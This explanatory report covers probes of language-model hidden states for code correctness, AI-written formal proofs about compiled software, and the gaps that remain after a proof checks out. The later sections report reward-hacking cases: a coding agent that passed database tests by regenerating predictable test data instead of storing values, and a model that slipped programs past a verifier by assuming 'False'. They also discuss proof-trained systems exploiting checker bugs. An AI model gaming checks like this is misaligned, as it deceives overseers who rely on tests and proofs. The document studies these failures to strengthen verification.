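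Hidden states do seem to contain information specific to the model, though. In tests on mathematics problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes predicted a model's failures better than human difficulty ratings did. The probes' predictions got worse when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. This would make sense if success depended more on reasoning that the model had not yet done when the probe read its state.

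### Coding agents and their future edits

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs tests over many steps. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded hidden states from 22,714 runs of two models on 1,231 tasks from real software projects. They trained probes to predict four properties of the code at each step:

- whether it parses or compiles
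- whether it passes all the tests
- whether it fails fewer tests than at the start
- whether it breaks a test that used to pass

Probes predicting whether code passes all the tests had an AUC of up to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and about 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2. Randomly shuffling the labels lowered the AUC to 0.5, so the probes had not simply memorised the data. Probes trained on one benchmark also worked on the other, with somewhat lower accuracy.

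Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the code would pass several steps later. On one benchmark, the AUC for Laguna-XS.2 fell from about 0.82 for the current code to 0.65 for the code 25 steps later, and on the other it fell from 0.77 to 0.55. They interpret these results as evidence that agents represent programs they have not yet written.

Simpler explanations could account for part of both results. The code always fails some of the tests when a task begins, so a probe can gain accuracy by recognising whether the agent has made an edit yet. The hidden state may also reflect test output the agent has just read. Predictions of future correctness may partly reflect the current code, since a typical run has 52 steps but only two edits, and the code is often unchanged 25 steps later. If the hidden state also shows that a task is easy, a probe can predict success at any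 distance, which might explain why the AUC on one benchmark was still about 0.60 at 50 steps. Shuffling the labels doesn't test for any of these cues.

### Readable results that the model can't yet use

Even if a hidden state contains the right information, the rest of the network may not be able to use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with short Python programs whose result is a single digit. One program starts with a = 3 and b = 4, replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a + 1) four times, and returns a, which is then 5.

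They applied two tests to the hidden state at each layer. The first was an ordinary probe for the digit. In the second, they inserted the hidden state into a new prompt that asked for the result but didn't contain the program, so the model's remaining layers had to produce the digit from that state alone.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the probe could read the right digit an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it in the second test. The first correct reading might sometimes be a lucky guess, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row.

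Some failures occurred before the result became usable and others after. In arithmetic programs, 36% of the results became usable, but later layers changed them and the model gave a wrong answer. Restoring the earlier hidden state at a later layer produced the right answer in about 48% of such cases, averaged over six types of program.

They also compared loops with versions that had each repetition written out on its own line. The probe could read the result at about the same depth in both, but the result became usable less often in the written-out version. The researchers then copied part of the activity in two late layers from the loop version into the matching written-out version. This corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while copying from an unrelated program corrected none. Unlike a probe's results, this is evidence that the copied activity affects the answer.

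The second test is stricter than normal use, where later layers can still use the program. The model sometimes answered correctly without ever passing this test. The experiment also covers only the result of one run, which is enough to determine whether a program without input is correct, but not enough for most other programs.

### What the labels measure

The correctness labels in all these studies come from test suites. HumanEval averages 7.8 tests per task and BigCodeBench averages 5.6. Suites this small can miss a bug, as tests with round numbers did in the earlier program that counts up to n in twos.

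A probe that reproduced such labels perfectly would miss the same bugs as the tests. An imperfect probe might by chance be right where the tests are wrong, but its accuracy score would count that as an error. High accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore evidence that a probe can predict whether code passes the tests, and it is evidence about correctness only as far as the tests capture the specification.

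### A probe is also an algorithm

Better labels would not make a probe reliable on every program. Running the network up to a certain layer, computing the score and comparing it with a threshold is an algorithm that always halts. Rice's theorem therefore applies to it as it does to the model's written verdicts. For the specification "for every whole number n, return 2n", a variant of the earlier contrary program defeats the probe:

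```
on input n:
    compute the probe's score for this program's own text
    if the score is above the threshold, return 2n + 1
    otherwise, return 2n
```

A high score from the probe makes the program incorrect, and a low score makes it correct. The same argument applies to a more complicated probe or one that reads every layer at once.

A perfect ranking of programs by correctness is impossible for the same reason as a perfect classifier. It would give every correct program a higher score than every incorrect one. Computers store scores in a fixed number of bits, so there are only finitely many possible scores, and some threshold would separate the two groups. Comparing a program's score to that threshold would then decide whether the program is correct, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

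No direction can therefore match correctness, or any other non-trivial semantic property, on all programs. The measured signals may still be useful, because the theorem doesn't determine how often a probe errs on the code people actually write. Experiments are needed to find where the direction differs from correctness.

### Telling meaning from surface cues

A direction that tracks what programs do should respond to changes in behaviour and ignore other changes. The running example allows three comparisons:

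| What changes | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| the text, but not the behaviour | replace the whole loop with "set i to 100" | stay high |
| one character and the behaviour | add 3 instead of 2 | fall |
| only the specification | for the version that reads n, allow only even numbers from 0 up instead of all whole numbers | rise |

The edited copies in the follow-up study are a version of the second comparison, and the directions did fairly well on them. The study covered the first comparison only in part, because the researchers rewrote incorrect programs but not correct ones.

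The third comparison would be especially informative because the task description changes while the program's text stays the same, so neither the program's style nor its origin can explain a change in the score. Both studies by Ribeiro and co-workers instead kept the task the same and changed the program. The task descriptions would still need to be similar in length and wording, or the probe might respond to differences in those.

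Passing all three comparisons on new kinds of programs would make surface cues an unlikely explanation, but it would not show that the model uses the information. To show that, a researcher would have to change the hidden state and observe the effect, as in the Othello experiment. Silva and colleagues leave this to future work.

An intervention on a correctness direction should change the model's verdict on a program without changing unrelated answers, such as which language the program is in. A change in behaviour alone would not be enough, because the direction may affect more than the verdict. When Lugoloobi and Russell pushed a small mathematics model's hidden states towards "easy", its accuracy rose on problems of every difficulty. Among other effects, the model no longer filled its remaining space by repeating one word, so the direction influenced more than its estimate of difficulty.

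## Can a model's guess be turned into a guarantee?

A language model can be wrong about whether a program is correct, but if it also writes a proof, a much simpler program can check that proof. The model can guess any number of times, because the checker rejects any proof with a faulty step. By late 2026, this method had worked on an operating-system kernel and on compiled code from more than a hundred libraries. The method does not get around undecidability, because for some correct programs the search never finds a proof.

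### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a finite list of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A proof checker tests the steps one at a time, so it always halts. Checking whether a text proves a given statement is therefore decidable, even when the statement is about a program's correctness.

Running the checker on every possible text, from the shortest up, will eventually find a proof if one exists, but no algorithm can determine in general when to give up. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, for any statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. To find out whether program A halts on input x, we could then check every text up to that length as a proof of "A halts on x". If A halts, a record of its run is a proof, so finding no proof would show that A runs forever. We could therefore decide whether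 any program halts, which is impossible.

A language model can make educated guesses at a proof instead of enumerating candidates blindly. Better guesses find a proof sooner, but they don't affect whether an accepted proof is valid. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. He writes that "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Kamath (2024) studied the same approach, called "guess-and-check", in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*.

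Even a low success rate can be enough, as in the trial on Erdős's problems. If each attempt has a 3% chance of producing a valid proof and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one, and the checker will identify it. In practice the gain is smaller, because one model's attempts often fail for the same reason.

Pérez-Acle showed that some correct programs also have no proof that a given sound checker would accept. When a model fails to find a proof, the program may be wrong, the proof may be too hard for the model to find, or the program may be correct but have no proof that the checker would accept. The model and checker together are therefore a sound but incomplete verifier.

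### A proof of the running example

To prove that the running example is correct, a model can propose a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Suppose it proposes "i is even and at most 100". A checker then has to confirm three conditions:

- **Start.** Before the loop, i is 0, which is even and at most 100.
- **Step.** Suppose i is even and at most 100, and the test "i is below 100" succeeds. An even number below 100 is at most 98, so after the program adds 2, i is still even and at most 100.
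- **Exit.** Suppose i is even and at most 100, and the test fails. Then i is at least 100 and at most 100, so it equals 100 and the assertion is true.

If I(i) stands for the proposed invariant, the conditions are:

I(0)

I(i) and i < 100 ⇒ I(i + 2)

I(i) and i ≥ 100 ⇒ i = 100

By induction, the start and step conditions make the invariant true every time execution reaches the loop test, and the exit condition then implies the assertion. The argument works for any statement that passes all three checks, so a bad guess can never make the checker accept an incorrect program. For example, if the loop adds 3 instead of 2, the assertion is false, so no statement can pass all three checks.

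Several plausible guesses fail even for the correct program:

| Proposed invariant | Start | Step | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| i is even and at most 100 | passes | passes | passes |
| i is at most 100 | passes | fails: 99 becomes 101 | passes |
| i is at most 101 | passes | passes | fails: i could be 101 |
| i is even | passes | passes | fails: i could be 102 |
| i is a multiple of 4 and at most 100 | passes | fails: 0 becomes 2 | passes |

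The guess "i is at most 100" fails the step check even though it is true in every run, because the check covers every value the guess allows, including 99, which never occurs. An invariant therefore has to be strong enough that if it holds before a pass, it also holds after it. Adding "i is even" rules out 99.

These checks prove only partial correctness. Turing suggested in 1949 that termination could be proved with a quantity that keeps decreasing, and the model can propose one. Here 100 − i works, because it is positive whenever the loop makes another pass, and each pass reduces it by 2.

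Running the program once would also have proved this example correct, but the same method works when there are infinitely many inputs. For the version that reads a nonnegative even number n, the invariant "i is even and at most n" passes all three checks for every such n. Each loop step preserves the invariant because different even numbers differ by at least 2, so if i is below n, then i + 2 is at most n.

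### Checking an invariant can also be hard

A solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can check all three conditions for the running example. The conditions involve only addition, comparison and evenness, and the truth of such statements about whole numbers is decidable.

This changes when a program multiplies variables together. No algorithm can decide every condition of that kind over the whole numbers, so a solver may run forever or stop without an answer even when the invariant is correct. The model can then write a step-by-step proof of the condition. This requires more writing from the model, but an algorithm can always check the proof.

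### Learning from a rejected guess

A solver that rejects a guess can usually provide a counterexample, such as i = 99 for "i is at most 100". A tool can pass this back to the model, which may then produce a stronger invariant that includes the fact that i is always even.

The counterexample doesn't necessarily reveal a bug, since 99 never occurs in a real run. But if the specification for the version that reads n allows all whole numbers, the guess "i is even and at most n" fails the step check at i = 6 and n = 7. The program does reach this state, and it ends with the wrong result. The model can tell which kind of counterexample it has by running the program with n = 7.

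A verifier can also split the work into two questions that it tries to answer at the same time:

1. Is the proposed statement true whenever execution reaches it?
2. If we ignore all runs in which the statement is false, is the assertion always true?

If both answers are yes, the program is partially correct. If the answer to question 2 is no, some real run violates the assertion, so the verifier has found a bug even if the guess was wrong. If only the answer to question 2 is yes, the guess doesn't establish whether the program is correct. Quokka, a 2025 system for testing how well language models propose invariants, also evaluates a guess by whether it helps a verifier prove the assertion.

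### Letting a model write the analyser's rules

A model can also propose the rules of a static analyser. In abstract interpretation, these rules are transfer functions, and each command needs one that covers every result the command can actually produce. A solver can look for a case that a proposed rule fails to cover.

For the command "set i to i times i" in the interval domain, a model might propose turning [a, b] into [a², b²], which works for [2, 3]. A solver could reject this rule with the counterexample [−1, 2]. The rule gives [1, 4], but i could be 0, and its square, 0, is outside that interval. The model might then propose [0, m], where m is the larger of a² and b². This rule is sound for every interval with finite bounds.

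The new rule is less precise for some intervals, such as [2, 3], which it turns into [0, 9] when the best answer is [4, 9]. The solver accepts the rule because the extra values can cause false alarms but not missed bugs. A rule that always returned [−∞, +∞] would pass the same check, so someone has to measure precision separately.

A certified rule works for every program that contains the command, whereas an invariant helps with only one loop. The model has to guess the rule correctly only once, and the finished analyser can run without the model.

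### From single functions to whole repositories

A benchmark from September 2025 tested "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The success rates were 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus (a verifier for Rust), and 26.8% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to a solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of it. The problem sets also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the difficulty of the languages alone.

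Most benchmarks of this kind covered single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 43 multi-module Lean projects translated from existing software, 30 from Python and 13 from languages designed for verification. Together the projects contain 743 functions for the agents to write and 2,705 specifications to prove.

One example is a program that keeps accounts for a bank. Its specification requires that when the program creates an account with an ID not already in use, the new account has a balance of zero. This requirement involves three functions, which create accounts, check whether an account exists, and look up a balance. Changing any of them can invalidate the proof.

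An agent solves a project only if it proves every specification. The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects. No agent solved any of 10 projects, whether it had to write both the code and the proofs or only the proofs for finished code.

The hardest specifications involved several modules at once or needed mathematics specific to the project. Agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of first proving intermediate results that many proofs could share.

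Being free to write the code helped agents in some projects because they could replace an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. If a specification covers only results, the simpler algorithm can meet it even if it is much slower. In harder projects, this freedom hurt because agents rewrote code in ways that broke proofs they had already finished.

Vero also lets an agent prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that the supplied code violates it. These proofs separate the agent's failures from some of the errors in the benchmark, and they exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

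### Proofs about compiled programs

In autumn 2026, three projects used language models to prove properties of compiled programs, which consist of the instructions a processor runs. A proof about the compiled program accounts for any error the compiler introduced, which a proof about the source code may miss.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a collaboration with the company Theorem to verify open-source libraries. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) introduced AlphaProof Code, a Google DeepMind system that verified encryption code from the messaging app Signal.

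| | xv6 | Open-source libraries | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof is about | the compiled kernel and the initial disk image | 239 compiled test programs for 123 libraries | one compiled test program |
| What it guarantees | the kernel stays in a valid state, and certain commands produce only permitted output | the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion | selected security properties of one-to-one sessions and messages |
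| Length of proof | 1.6 million lines of Rocq | about 180 million lines of Rocq | over 3 million lines of Lean, or about 6.5 million by another count |
| Time | 102 days | a few weeks | four weeks |

### The xv6 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that divides memory and processor time among programs and controls the hardware. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 instructions, so the proof has more than 180 lines for each instruction. The proof also covers some ordinary programs, such as the shell, which reads the user's commands.

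The main theorem implies that when a user types "echo hello world", the system can respond only with "hello world" or with one of a list of error messages, for example because it has run out of memory. This holds for every order in which eight processor cores might carry out their steps, even if the power fails at any moment and the machine restarts. A bug almost anywhere in the kernel could violate this guarantee.

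Considering every possible order of the cores' instructions separately would be impractical, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic. The proof tracks which core owns each piece of memory and lets a core use only what it owns. They could then reason about one core at a time, instruction by instruction, as if no other core could interfere. A general theorem extends the result to all the ways the cores' instructions can interleave.

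Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote much of the proof. The two researchers designed the framework and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. They did not have to read the proofs, because Rocq checked them. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

The theorem is about safety, meaning that nothing forbidden ever happens. Like partial correctness, it would also hold for a system that never printed anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that one can run xv6 and see that it prints, but they have not proved that every process keeps making progress or that one process can't learn another's secrets.

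The guarantee depends on Rocq and on a formal model of the computer. The researchers took the processor model from RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set, and added memory, devices and power failures. They assume, for instance, that a power failure never leaves a disk sector half written, and that certain rules govern when one core's write to memory becomes visible to another.

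### 123 open-source libraries

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running code on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to part of a library. The test already implies a specification, which is that no input should make the program crash, so the researchers didn't have to write a new one for each library.

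According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's no-crash proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 10^(150 million) such inputs, so fuzzing can try only a negligible share of them. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a proof for a program with 18,000 instructions takes about 600,000 lines.

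The theorem assumes that the program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built into one file. It also assumes that Linux behaves as the model describes. The result covers only the parts of a library that the fuzz test uses. Most of the proofs don't show that the output is right, so a library that decompressed every file into the wrong text could pass as long as it never crashed. For the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for the data format.

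OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. If a program needed a fix, the theorem can only apply to the repaired version, so the guarantee doesn't cover users who still run the old one. Some programs remained unproved, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those too.

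*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on different hardware, mostly x86 or ARM processors, and with a different version of the standard C library. The proof does not carry over to these users because their compiled program is different, even if the source code is the same.

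The difference can be large even for simple tasks. Leip compares two versions of a function that checks whether two pieces of text are equal. The RISC-V version in the library Anthropic used has 14 instructions and four jumps, while the version that runs on Leip's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The security companies Zellic and V12 have used language models and human experts to prove how one complete x86 program behaves, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Their theorem assumes a specific processor model and assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to get stuck before its main part begins.

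### Signal's encryption

Signal's protocol lets two people exchange messages that nobody else can read. Even if the design is correct, a programming error can leak a secret it protects, so AlphaProof Code examined compiled code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the verified code as a small program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. The proof did not cover the whole app or all of libsignal, the library that contains the protocol.

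Human experts decided what to prove, and agents based on Google's Gemini models wrote the proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that people had to review only about 1% of the code. They still had to make sure the theorem expressed the security properties they wanted, because Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the theorem.

A proof that encrypted messages stay secret also needs unproven mathematical assumptions. Protocols like Signal's let two people agree on a secret key over a channel that others can read. If P = NP, an attacker could work out the key efficiently, so an unconditional proof that no efficient attacker can do this would also prove that P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved that, so a security proof has to assume that certain problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. Verifying the compiled code more thoroughly does not remove this assumption.

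DeepMind also tested the system on faulty code by putting two old bugs back into a separate copy. Schock reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. Such a proof is much more informative than a failure to prove the code secure, which could also happen if the code were correct but the proof too hard to find.

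## What can still be wrong after a proof has been checked?

Software can fail even after a checker has accepted a proof that it is correct. The theorem may cover only part of the software, or the specification may leave out something users need. The theorem also relies on a mathematical description of the program and the computer, which may not match the real ones. The compiler, the runtime and the proof checker can also contain bugs.

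### Errors outside the proof

AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version in Lean of the compression library zlib, and proved that it loses no data. Their main theorem covers every compression level and all data of less than one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the AI chose the size limit because it was enough to complete the proof, and the limit is unrelated to compression.

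*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not stop early because the code was verified, and asked Claude to look for bugs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the code 105,823,818 times. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

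One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. No theorem covered this part of the code. An archive records how large its contents are, and the program requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A tiny archive with an enormous recorded size could therefore crash the program.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every Lean program. When a program requested an extremely large array, the runtime's calculation of the required space wrapped around to a small number. The program could then write past the end of the memory it received. The proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime works, so they could not reveal the fault.

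The blog post compares this with a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs. They found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a verified compiler, but none in its verified optimisation passes. The 105 million runs on lean-zip were useful mainly because they also tested code and assumptions that the proof did not cover.

### A true theorem can say too little

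Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the result must be in ascending order. A function that always returns the empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept the proof. Adding requirements one at a time rules out more of the wrong functions:

| The result must | A wrong result that still meets the specification |
|---|---|
| be in ascending order | the empty list, for any input |
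| also have as many entries as the input | 0, 0, 0 for the input 2, 1, 2 |
| also contain the same values as the input | 1, 1, 2 for the input 2, 1, 2 |
| also contain each value as often as the input does | none |

The theorem about lean-zip has a similar gap. It would also be true if "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that lean-zip makes files smaller or that other programs can read the compressed files. The evidence for that comes from zlib's existing tests, which lean-zip passed.

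A specification can also assume too much about the input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a language model that had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Every claim about such an x is true, so the Lean version of the false claim is true. Similarly, if no input satisfies the conditions a specification places on inputs, every program meets that specification.

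*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such problems occur when language models write specifications for Rust programs. One specification was for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to have the same length as the shortest list but did not require it to be in the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it allowed [9].

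Wang and colleagues evaluated 13,716 files from five models. Each file contained a program, a specification and a proof. Three further checks looked for trivially true specifications, tested each specification on known inputs and outputs, and compared it with a reference specification. Only 42.3% of the files that the verifier accepted passed all three. The tests alone rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. Among the files that passed the tests, the researchers could prove that 63.2% had specifications equivalent to the reference.

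The 42.3% probably leaves out some good specifications, because a failed attempt to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ. Some of the references also seem to be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious ones and marked 36 as probably defective. After they repaired one of them, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

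A model that reads a faulty program can also copy the fault into the specification. Given the version of the running example that adds 3, it might specify that i must end at 102. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that would let an incorrect program pass. For each of the three models tested, more than half of these specifications had copied the fault (82% for GPT-5.5), and the rest were too weak.

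### A theorem about one sequence of calls

Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 open-source libraries use existing fuzz tests as specifications. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) objects that a fuzz test typically calls the library's functions in one fixed order, so a proof about the test covers only that order.

One example is a small library that reads data in pieces. It should limit each read to the number of bytes that remain, but it mistakenly uses the total number of bytes. The fuzz test reads only once, from the beginning, when the two numbers are the same, so the theorem that the test never crashes is true. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data, the second read continues 16 bytes past the end.

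Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz tests with "verification harnesses". A verification harness turns its input into a sequence of calls and allows every sequence that the library's rules permit. A proof about the harness therefore covers every program that follows those rules. An attempt to prove the example library safe would expose the bug.

Harnesses for 29 libraries have been published as challenges for AI systems. These proofs are harder than earlier ones because they must cover call sequences of any length. The harnesses also depend on correct rules about which calls a library's user may make. AI agents worked out these rules from code and documentation, and people checked the results. A rule that wrongly forbids a call can hide a bug in the library, and if a rule wrongly permits a call, a user's mistake can be mistaken for a library bug.

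### The dispute over libcrux

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptography library in Rust, and has verified parts of it. In February 2026, Cryspen disagreed publicly with the firm Symbolic Software about what those proofs guarantee.

Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's position in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He acknowledged recent bugs in unverified parts of libcrux but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also stressed that the guarantees cover only the verified modules and depend on the compiler and the verification tools. The developers of HACL*, an older library from which libcrux takes some code, had twice found errors in the specifications they were using.

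Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* responded with three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key:

- A specification used the wrong constant for rounding. Decompressing 0 should always give 0, but in one setting the specification required 832.
- Another specification left out a conversion, so it added numbers that were in two different representations.
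- A lemma, or intermediate result, stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit.

Symbolic Software itself says the Rust code did the rounding and the conversion correctly, so these specification errors didn't make the program produce wrong results. They went unnoticed because, under the default settings, the proof checker accepted the relevant modules without checking them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed these modules as verified.

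A full check should have failed and exposed the error in the specification, because the code was right and did not match it. Symbolic Software argues instead that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong specification. A wrong specification is more dangerous when the code contains the same mistake, because the proof can then succeed.

The two accounts differ partly because Bhargavan was writing about the verified code, while Symbolic Software's later findings concern specifications and proofs. Whether those findings count as "bugs in the verified code" depends on whether that phrase includes the specifications. But if the checker skipped a module, nobody had a checked proof of it, even if its code was correct.

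In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) later expanded Symbolic Software's case to thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal, and the other four were in specifications or proofs. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that in March Cryspen fixed two of the nine, both of which violated a digital signature standard, and credited their discoverer.

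### The model and the real system

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that no proof can close. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions the proof assumes and those in which the program runs.

In one reported case, a coding agent had to speed up a database. It made the database six times faster, and the result passed every correctness test, but the database no longer stored the values it received. The test data was predictable, so the program regenerated the values when a test read them. Nobody had written down that a database must store arbitrary values, which was a requirement gap. The test data was also unlike real data, which was a model gap. The program would also have passed a proof check based on the same requirements and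 assumptions.

Assumptions can also become false after the proof is finished. For example, an update to a graphics driver might leave less memory for a program that used to run correctly.

When a language model translates a program into Lean or another formal language and proves theorems about the translation, those theorems may not hold for the original program. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, cite a benchmark that includes a translation of ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers. The real program replaces a server's old vote when a new one arrives, but the translation kept both. Models' translations in that benchmark scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on how well they matched the real code.

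A translator that applies fixed rules is easier to trust because engineers can prove each rule correct. Proofs about compiled programs avoid translating the source code but still need a model of the processor. An easier but less reliable check is to run the program and its translation on the same random inputs and compare the results.

### Faults in the proof checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean accepted it, but it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to a bug in Lean's kernel and used the bug to prove "False", a statement that is false by definition. Every statement follows from "False", so a checker that accepts a proof of it can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

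Leonardo de Moura, the lead developer of Lean, explained the cause in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's users can define data types that contain other types. For some of these definitions, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary definition and checks that instead. This step could drop parts of the original definition, which the kernel then never checked. The developers proposed a fix within an hour of the report, and Lean (2026) released a corrected version the same day.

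The bug was in Lean's code, not in the logic that Lean is based on. It couldn't affect a proof by accident, because Lean checks ordinary definitions before they reach the kernel. Only a program that passed a definition directly to the kernel could exploit the bug.

The second case, which did not involve a kernel fault, was a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean can establish some facts by compiling and running a program, which is faster than checking each step but requires trust in the compiled code. For one function that cuts out part of a text, the compiled code and the mathematical definition gave different results on extreme inputs. Together, these results formed a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

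Trail of Bits, a security company, found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error within about three hours and the mismatch after five days.

Users could spot the false Fermat proof because Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and the list for this proof included an extra entry for the compiled code. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the list for the false Collatz disproof was empty, so users had no such warning. He also quotes de Moura as saying, "This is going to keep happening."

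Lean's developers had already fixed a different kernel bug on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, they fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove "False", two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

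All these faults required deliberately constructed input, so they are a small risk for someone trying to write a valid proof. They matter more when a proof comes from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted, because the system might learn to exploit a fault. Models have already used simpler tricks; one learned to get programs past a verifier by adding "False" as an assumption.

### Independent checkers

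A second checker, written by someone else, makes it harder for a false proof to pass. One such checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources, can run both nanoda and the official kernel.

If two checkers each accepted one invalid proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But several cases show that their errors are not independent:

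- The developer of a third checker, lean4lean, had adapted its handling of data types from the official kernel, so it had the same bug as the kernel in July.
- One of the invalid proofs that Selsam reported in September fooled both the official kernel and nanoda.
- The false Collatz disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. It exploited two unrelated bugs at once, one in each checker.

The bug in Bailey's checker had been fixed a week before the kernel bug became known. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, as long as users keep both checkers up to date. Developers have also turned the Collatz fault into a test for all Lean checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*.

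### Evidence for a solver's "no"

Many verifiers rely on a solver instead of a small kernel. Anyone can confirm a counterexample that the solver finds, but if it reports that none exists, there is nothing to inspect, and a bug in the solver can let an incorrect program pass.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, requires the solver to justify a "no" with a certificate that a verified checker can test. Suppose a solver finds that these four statements can't all be true:

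1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate needs only two more lines:

5. x, because if x were false, line 1 would require y to be true and line 2 would require it to be false.
6. A contradiction, because x is true by line 5, so line 3 requires y to be true and line 4 requires it to be false.

Each line names the earlier lines it depends on, so the checker doesn't have to search.

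AI agents wrote all the code and proofs in Philipp's system. For most types of certificate, they built two checkers, one in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one in Rust, and proved both sound. The system certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 Rust packages. The project also found faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including the widely used solver z3.

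A verified checker can still give a wrong verdict if the proof covers too little of its code. In one test, a version of the checker with two commands swapped passed verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The proof covered the decision but not the code that reported it, so Philipp's system now verifies that code too.

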